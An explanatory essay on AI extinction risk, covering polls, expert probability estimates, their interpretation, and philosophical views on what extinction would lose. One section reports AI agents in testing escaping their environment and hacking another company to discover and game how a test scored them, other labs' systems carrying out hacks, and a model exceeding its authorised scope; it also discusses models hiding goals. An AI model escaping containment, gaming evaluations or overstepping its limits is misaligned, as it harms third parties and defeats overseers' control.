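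People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely various futures were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 63 percent thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, and 61 percent thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have called both of the last two likely, though they are hard to reconcile.

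The same thing happened in the first American study by Coleman and colleagues. Asked about extinction by itself, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But 71 percent said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate of it to be the highest priority. At least a third of the participants must therefore have agreed that reducing the risk should come first while also giving numbers that implied it shouldn't.

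The worry can still be sincere. A parent may be frightened by the idea of extinction whenever someone mentions it, and think about it at no other time. But the polls are poor evidence that most people have considered the danger carefully and decided to give it a modest place in their lives, since many may never have had to choose. Polls also can't show whether that modest place is right. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating majority opinion on this subject as a good guide to reality.

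### Slowing, pausing or stopping

In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and Theusch's main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

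Support for a pause depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48 percent favored pausing development, 31 percent favored continuing, and 22 percent didn't know. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Some who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. In the CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

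The highest figures come from questions about a specific proposal. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans. A week later, only 44 percent of right-leaning voters in Politico's poll wanted a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. Promising safety in the question probably makes a pause more attractive.

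Competition with China makes the answers harder to interpret. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, people had to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. On another question, 55 percent said slowing down would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. Many people seem to want the United States to win the race but seem willing to give up the lead if they have to choose.

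The broadest agreement is about regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". This is better evidence than answers to a question about concern, because the question mentions a drawback. But slower development would first hurt the companies, which three-quarters of the same respondents distrusted. The CBS News poll found that people expect AI to help with medical discoveries, and some of them might answer differently if told that safety standards would delay a cure they were waiting for.

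## How likely it is, and whether such estimates can guide anyone

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The figure was his own, not the company's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out.

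His estimate is clearer than most because it specifies both an event (everyone dies) and a period (ten years). Many other quoted figures have no period, depend on a condition, or describe something milder than extinction, so ranking them from lowest to highest means comparing answers to different questions.

### What each figure is an estimate of

Several people who work or have worked at AI companies have given their own estimates, some of which are collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Surveys cover more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version of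 the question, which 1,321 of them answered.

AI Impacts repeated that survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to a Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The newest large set of forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, made by a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026.

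| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% | CBS News |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
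| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% | Axios |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, 2024 (median) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 10% | Smartmania |
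| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The surveys of AI researchers combine extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to live on comfortably under machine rule could answer 50 percent while thinking extinction very unlikely. This distinction is easily lost. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the researchers' median view as something like a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His description leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition that was not in the survey question.

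The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people, which is far short of extinction. Any sudden extinction caused by AI would count as such a catastrophe, so no panelist could consistently think it more likely. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of the catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger's probability for extinction is at least twice that 2050 estimate and covers less than half the time.

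The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18 percent. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share of them change their answers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and it is hard to know whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question before it began. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies and acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies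 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the experts are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought it was low. A third group said too little is known to give an estimate. Any average leaves out people who give no estimate, which makes the experts as a whole look more willing to name a number than they are.

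Asking a chatbot to estimate the risk doesn't provide a second opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. The researchers think the models were probably reproducing their training data, including published polls of experts.

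### When advanced AI will arrive is a separate forecast

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't estimate whether people would survive it, though an early date is often treated as a prediction of extinction. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier the answer had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the date shifted by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour, although the two events sound almost the same.

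Leaving aside the ways AI could kill everyone without superintelligence, the two forecasts combine like this:

chance of extinction within ten years = chance of superintelligence within ten years × chance that it kills everyone in that time.

Two people can therefore both put the risk at 10 percent while disagreeing about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. An optimist about alignment might think superintelligence is 90 percent likely within ten years but has only a one in nine chance of killing everyone. A pessimist who accepts Nate Soares's figure of 95 percent for the chance that it kills everyone gets the same result if superintelligence is only about 10.5 percent likely to arrive in that time. If progress sped up, the pessimist's estimate could rise severalfold, while the optimist's could rise only slightly. A breakthrough in alignment would reassure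 the optimist about a world that already had superintelligence far more than any delay would.

### The risk in a single year

Yearly figures make these estimates easier to compare with ordinary dangers. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk over the whole period and *n* is the number of years. A 5 percent risk over a century comes to about 0.05 percent a year, and a 10 percent risk over ten years to about 1 percent a year. The second yearly risk is about twenty times the first, although the total risk is only twice as large.

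In recent American life tables, a 35-year-old has a roughly 0.2 percent chance of dying within a year; the figure is higher for men and lower for women. The 5 percent estimate would raise that risk by about a quarter. Most people would not notice the increase, though they might pay something to avoid it. At 10 percent over ten years, AI would be about five times as dangerous to a 35-year-old as everything else combined. Their total risk would be close to that of an American in their early sixties. People that age do begin to think differently about the future, but they still buy houses and plant trees.

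These averages don't show when the danger would come. Hubinger says that the risk from current models is low, so he presumably expects most of his 10 percent in later years. If nearly all of it fell in the last five years, the yearly risk would be close to zero at first and then about 2 percent. That matters for decisions people can revise, because they would have a few years to learn more. The century figure also includes decades that today's adults won't see. If the risk were spread evenly, then instead of 5 percent, a 35-year-old with about 45 years left would face a little over 2 percent in their lifetime.

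### Whether such numbers mean anything

Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory to calculate from. Insurers can price fire policies because many houses have burned, and astronomers can calculate asteroids' orbits even though they have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often give their best guess, known in the field as "p(doom)". He allows that such guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants policymakers to use other ways of handling uncertainty too.

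Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that forecasters can't assess AI by asking what would happen if people did nothing, as they can with some other dangers, because AI exists only because people build it. They suspect that forecasters imagine AI becoming more capable while safety stays the same, which they call "hopelessly unrealistic" because companies normally try to make their products controllable. This is a good reason to ask what a forecaster has assumed about safety, but a weaker reason to expect a low risk, since companies can work on control and still fall behind AI's growing capabilities.

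Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every p(doom) as a degree of belief, a fact about the person who holds it and not about the world. The rules of probability require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's can be. If each multiplies his figure by the same 8 billion lives, their totals for expected deaths will differ by a factor of about 10,000, and the calculation doesn't show which of them is right.

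The estimates also depend on how the question is worded and how the answer is calculated. According to a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about a forecasting tournament, the tournament's report found that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* states its estimate more precisely than anyone could justify. In it, a careful amateur forecaster explains that the estimate rose over a year mostly because they had abandoned a mistaken method of calculation, and only modestly because of new evidence.

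According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Enormous uncertainty about safety is also a reason for alarm. If Boeing's engineers had no idea whether a new aircraft would crash, that would be a reason not to board it.

Defenders of these estimates reply that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000. A government that rejects the spending because the probability is unknown acts as it would if it had concluded that the effect was smaller, so low estimates need as much defence as high ones.

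A comment on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a very low estimate. The commenter reasons that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, and then lowers this to one in ten million because humans are resilient and live all over the world. That would mean 800 expected deaths over ten years, too few to make extinction a priority. But no other mammal has tried to build something more intelligent than itself. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the comparison with mammals is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 10 percent, then the overall risk is at least 0.1 percent, ten thousand times the commenter's figure. A person should therefore hold a very low estimate only if they are almost certain of the reasoning behind it.

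Still, a choice implies a range of probabilities rather than a single number. A government that pays for safety research could believe that the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. An estimate only has to be precise enough to show whether the risk justifies a particular action, and the precision needed varies with the action. Few people would need to know whether the risk was 2 or 20 percent before approving a modest research budget. They probably would need to know before halting an industry for a generation, but nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

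### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss, with good reason. In a story that Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and Bostrom later retold with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim, an unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him many times over. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets, a person who maximises expected value should hand the wallet over. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

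The underlying worry is fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it implies that one should give up any certain good for any nonzero chance of a large enough prize. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Someone who followed it strictly would let a far-fetched story decide how they lived if its stakes were large enough.

If the chance that AI kills everyone were one in a billion, people could fairly object to worrying about it. The expected deaths among people now alive would be eight, about as many as die every four seconds from other causes. Making extinction a priority would then require counting future people. If there could be 10 quadrillion of them, the expected loss would rise to 10 million lives, but nobody can check that population figure. Someone else could claim a danger to 100 quintillion people, and it would take priority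 even at odds of one in a trillion because the expected loss would be larger. At such odds, it is also very hard to know whether a precaution would lower the risk or raise it.

If AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 400 million, counting only people already alive. That justifies concern without astronomical stakes, and a rival prediction can't outweigh it by claiming a larger toll unless that prediction is also fairly likely. A patient whose surgeon warned of a one in twenty chance of dying during an operation might doubt the figure, but wouldn't suspect a philosophical trick. The estimate is also the sensible thing to doubt about AI.

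One way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 as the limit, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't fear it. But anyone can get a danger below the limit by dividing it into shorter periods. A 5 percent risk over a century is five times Buffon's limit when measured by the year, but only about one in 700,000 when measured by the day. The rule is reasonable only if it applies to the whole danger, and a 5 percent risk is far above the limit.

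A single donor might lower the risk of extinction by only one in a billion, but a million such donors would together lower it by a tenth of a percentage point. Caring about so small a chance can seem fanatical, but the donor is more like a voter than like the victim in Pascal's mugging, because a million people who gave their wallets to muggers would achieve nothing.

### How each side reads the events of 2026

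In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. According to Smartmania, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and how to trick it. Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks.

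Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) calls the attack partly what people who feared superintelligence had long worried about. The agents had an ordinary aim, doing well on a test, but attacked a company that had nothing to do with setting it. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that September, said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

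Someone who regards AI as a normal technology can see these incidents as a series of engineering failures. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic deliberately ran its models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and that badly configured test environments contributed to its incidents. Companies can correct such mistakes. Breaking into a computer is also far less difficult than killing 8 billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole structure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

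Xing's objection is a good reason to lower an estimate of the chance of extinction by plague within ten years. The objection is weaker against a system that can learn from repeated failures or recruit skilled people, and it has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which needs no virus. Larsen's reply shows how an AI could get around one obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the virus would work or reach everyone.

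How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely they were if MIRI is right than if it is wrong. Suppose someone gives MIRI's view a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If incidents like these were twice as likely on that view, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If careless testing made them equally likely on either view, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Much of the argument about the summer of 2026 is implicitly about this ratio of likelihoods. A ratio of exactly one is hard to defend, because MIRI expects capable systems to pursue goals by whatever means work, whereas people who trusted companies to keep their systems under control had less reason to expect several companies to fail within months.

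Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Pessimists take this as evidence that a leading company can't make its best system obey limits. Others take it as evidence that safeguards work, since the company found the fault and gave up a release that would have made money. Both inferences are reasonable. The first concerns how hard the problem is, and the second concerns how companies behave when they notice it, whereas MIRI's main fear is a fault that the company doesn't notice.

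Anthropic's finding that AI has not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research helps the sceptics more. If AI were already improving itself rapidly, the companies building it should be among the first to see the effect. But research could be 50% faster without having doubled in pace, and outsiders can't easily check a company's measure of its own progress. The finding should matter most to people whose estimates depend on very fast progress, and less to those who expect superintelligence to be lethal whenever it arrives.

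### What would change people's minds

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction directly and report the result, but forecasters can say in advance what they would expect to see leading up to it.

A sustained doubling of research speed, followed by a second doubling in less time, should worry people who now think the risk is small. They should also worry if a model hid the same aim across many unrelated tests when nothing in its training had rewarded that aim. Perhaps the most serious sign would be an incident that a company noticed but could not stop, because the normal-technology view depends on people being able to cut off a misbehaving system's access.

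For people with high estimates, a few years without incident would be little evidence of safety, since they expect a dangerous system to behave well while it is weak. A more informative test would have one team train hidden goals into some models and another team try to find them without being told which models have them. If the second team almost always succeeded, even as the models became more capable, that would undermine MIRI's claim that developers can't tell what a system is really pursuing. Success with today's models alone would be encouraging but inconclusive.

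Governments could also change the estimates by showing that they can stop a dangerous AI system. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gives an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though both had already been released. Someone like Soares should become more hopeful if governments showed they could stop companies from building superintelligence.

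The same panel sees a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event would show that AI can do great harm, which many sceptics already accept. Some of the panel's forecasters expect such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If the event happens, the rules that governments adopt over the next year or two will be better evidence about the risk of extinction than the death toll.

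## What would be lost if there were no more people

Even if forecasters agreed on the chance of extinction, people would still disagree about how bad it would be. Some would count only the 8 billion people who would die. Others would add the music, science and family life that future generations would have had, and might think this was the larger part of the loss.

Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the lasting state in which there are no more people. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or dread both.

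Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. People who hold an equivalence view think nothing else about extinction is bad. Torres, who holds such a view with some qualifications, infers that extinction raises no moral problem of its own, and that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible one simply because it would have the highest death toll. People who hold a further-loss view think being extinct is also bad, either in itself or because of what it would prevent, even if no one suffers. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them would condemn anyone who killed people to bring it about.

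All three groups oppose a violent end, so a peaceful one shows their disagreement better. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children. People live out their normal lives, machines look after the last of them, and after about 120 years the last person dies of old age. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this, because nobody suffered or died early. Someone with a further-loss view could call it a tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist would welcome it. Without the machines, the last people would grow old with no nurses or farmers, and all three groups would object to that.

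### The people who would never be born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars, but he thought the reverse.

The survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of people could rebuild, and their descendants could go on for a very long time. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a stable population and lifetimes of a century, 500 trillion more people would be born, which is more than 60,000 for each person alive today. If only deaths counted, Parfit would clearly be wrong, because with 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99 percent kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest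 adds 80 million.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he wrote that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". As a utilitarian, he added up the happiness in all lives, so a happy life that never begins makes the total smaller.

It is hard to say who would lose if there were no more people. A couple who decide against a third child don't usually think they have wronged that child, who will never exist to miss anything. If they have done nothing wrong, it is hard to see how billions of similar decisions could add up to the greatest of crimes. A utilitarian can reply that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, as in the climate policy example Shiller uses to argue for artificial successors. But an overheated world, unlike an empty one, has people who must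 live in it, so one can accept that future people should have good lives without accepting that there must be future people.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality would disappear from the world with them. He therefore proposed a new imperative, that nobody should act in a way that destroys the possibility of future life capable of such responsibility. A generation that had no children would break this rule. The rule doesn't depend on the number of lives, so a population of a few million could satisfy it as well as one of many trillions.

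Jonas's argument avoids some strange conclusions about how many children people ought to have. But the duty he describes isn't owed to anyone in particular, and in an empty world no one would be failing to meet a responsibility. The argument will mainly persuade people who already think the world is better for having responsible beings in it.

### What the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler's argument matters more for present life because it makes extinction a loss to people who already exist. In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures given at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after we die. He doesn't believe that we survive our own deaths, and he limits his claims to people who share that disbelief.

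Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. They would be dismayed, and few would say that it didn't matter because they wouldn't be there to see it. Nor would many weigh the end of torture and genocide against the end of love and friendship to decide whether the news was good. Scheffler thinks they would also lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, may be working towards a cure that is decades away and would mostly help people not yet born. She can work cheerfully although she expects to die before anyone finds it, but the work would seem pointless if everyone else were going to die soon after her.

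The asteroid would also kill people she loves, which is enough to explain her horror. To rule out that explanation, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humanity has become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but people sink into apathy. They even lose interest in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to try to revive it. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

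If the conjecture is right, people are less selfish than they seem. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and governments don't treat this as a crisis, but the news that no more strangers would be born would be a catastrophe. Scheffler considers the objection that people would only fear growing old with nobody to look after them, and replies that they would still be horrified if robots could provide the care. He first thought of such robots as science fiction, but later found news reports of companies developing them.

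People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship might matter even more, although friends would have fewer outside interests to share. The news that humanity would end wouldn't spoil a game of Monopoly, because putting a hotel on a square already had no purpose outside the game.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin, as Scheffler admits, since it consists of a novel and his own sense of how people would react. It is also unclear how close the end would have to be. Bertrand Russell believed that all human achievement would perish with the solar system, and he kept working. People seem to need humanity to have a reasonably long future, but not an endless one. The conjecture also assumes that people regard the end as certain. If the cancer researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before anyone could use her cure, she still has 90 percent of her original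 reason to look for it.

Scheffler separates the prediction that people would stop valuing their work from the claim that the work would really be worth less, since people might be mistaken. He finds such a mistake implausible for cancer research but is less sure about history or philosophy, which might be just as worthwhile in a world that was about to end. He also imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity had a future, and he thinks most of us would not regard taking it as equivalent to having the future restored. If he is right, people want others to actually live after them, and merely believing that others will would not satisfy that desire.

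In the childless case, people might suffer less than they do in James's novel, because they chose not to have children, and couples who make that choice don't feel the way couples who can't have children do. But each person might have assumed that others would have children, and then been appalled to discover that nobody had. Their despair would be part of going extinct, so someone with an equivalence view would have to count it. If Scheffler's conjecture is right, then, even people who give no weight to the unborn could have reason to think a peaceful extinction bad.

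Scheffler (2013), in *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, concludes that we have reason to protect humanity's future both because we have obligations to our descendants and because they already matter so much to us. A woman who is unmoved by Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people may still care deeply whether anyone will sing the songs she taught her daughter.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal standpoint, when humanity disappears, because some generation will be the last whatever we do. Delaying the end passes the disappointment of being last to other people. But Lenman also thinks it reasonable to want successors who will remember us and value our work, which can give people alive now a personal reason for not wanting to be the last generation.

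### Whether anyone could object

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. An objection has to come from someone's own standpoint. People who never exist have no standpoint, and neither does civilisation, so she admits only the reasons about pain, death and trauma.

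On her view, the childless generation would do nothing wrong as long as nobody suffered against their will. The losses Scheffler describes could count as psychological trauma. A composer might complain that other people's decisions not to have children had made her work pointless. But they could answer that she was asking them to bear and raise children they didn't want, which is a much heavier burden than hers. A contractualist would probably side with them.

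Under contractualism, people have a strong complaint against an AI company that recklessly puts everyone's future at risk, even if they have none against their childless neighbours. The people at risk haven't agreed to it, and the company's owners might lose only money by holding back.

Someone could reject Finneron-Burns's decision to exclude people who might never exist. Most contractualists would let future people object to badly buried nuclear waste, though nobody can say who they will be. She can answer that people will exist to suffer from the waste, but nobody suffers from never being born. A better reply to her is that an event can be very sad without anyone having done wrong. If the last speaker of a language dies, something valuable is lost even if nobody had a duty to learn it.

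### The case for ending procreation

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks the childless generation would be doing the right thing. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over life and no disadvantage. In support, he argues that people pity those who suffer on a distant island but don't mourn the happy families who might have lived on an uninhabited one.

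Benatar accepts only what he calls a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. He rejects a killing-extinction because people who already exist usually have an interest in going on living. He allows that having some children along the way might be justified if the last generation would otherwise be too miserable. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose reasons are mainly environmental, has the motto "May we live long and die out."

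Benatar's argument depends on treating pain and pleasure differently. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody benefits, it isn't obvious why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody misses it. Someone who treats pain and pleasure alike can weigh the good in a life against the bad, and most people think their own lives are good on balance. Benatar replies that people overrate their lives, and some surely do. But his asymmetry also implies that a long and joyful life containing a single pinprick would have been better never started, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt one of his premises.

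Benatar's view is also very different from successionism. If AI systems could feel pain, his argument would count against creating them just as it counts against having children.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in studies with 2,507 participants. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. On average, they also rated preventing it as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care. When Coleman and colleagues later surveyed Americans, respondents ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, which suggests that the priority people give it depends heavily on whether they have to rank their concerns.

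In the main experiment, British participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups answered the same questions about altered scenarios.

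| Scenario | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Kills people, but survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

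*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad, from Schubert and colleagues.*

Parfit was right about most people. The same team ran the replications in the American and Oxford columns, and the main pattern held in both, though independent replications would be stronger evidence. The sterility result replicated less well, since the increase over the unprompted scenario was large in Britain but fell just short of statistical significance in the United States. Even in the sterility scenario, the closest of the five to the childless case, fewer than half of either group found extinction uniquely bad.

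This doesn't mean that most people hold an equivalence view. With 8 billion people alive, the catastrophe that kills 80 percent kills 6.4 billion, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion deaths. A participant who thought losing humanity's future was as bad as another 3 billion deaths would still judge the first 6.4 billion deaths to be the greater loss. To find extinction uniquely bad, they would have to think the lost future was at least as bad as about 4.8 billion deaths. The experiment therefore misses people who think the lost future is a very large loss, but smaller than that.

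Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. The results fit that explanation, but participants were reminded only that humanity could have a long future if it survived and would have none if it didn't. A philosopher with an equivalence view would have wanted the reminder to add that no one would be left to miss that future. The scenario with the highest figures also included a world without war, crime or sadness, which no real policy can offer. The participants who chose the last step in that scenario were saying that it would be terrible to lose a utopia, and they may have felt much less strongly about losing a future like the present.

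In a separate study, the researchers questioned 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The group was small and recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter, but its answers differed sharply from the public's. This difference may help explain why campaigners and voters can agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

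However, public opinion may not be very settled. Schubert, in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, calls people's views "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and most people have thought little about them. If a four-sentence reminder can double the share of people who give a particular answer, neither the figure before nor the figure after reliably shows what people would think after a month of reflection.

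### What depends on the answer

Hardly anyone defends killing everybody. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group that has called for the extermination of humanity. For everyone else, the deaths alone are a reason to prevent a violent AI takeover, and the expected-deaths argument relies only on that reason. The dispute over whether extinction is bad apart from the deaths matters when preventing extinction competes with preventing something else.

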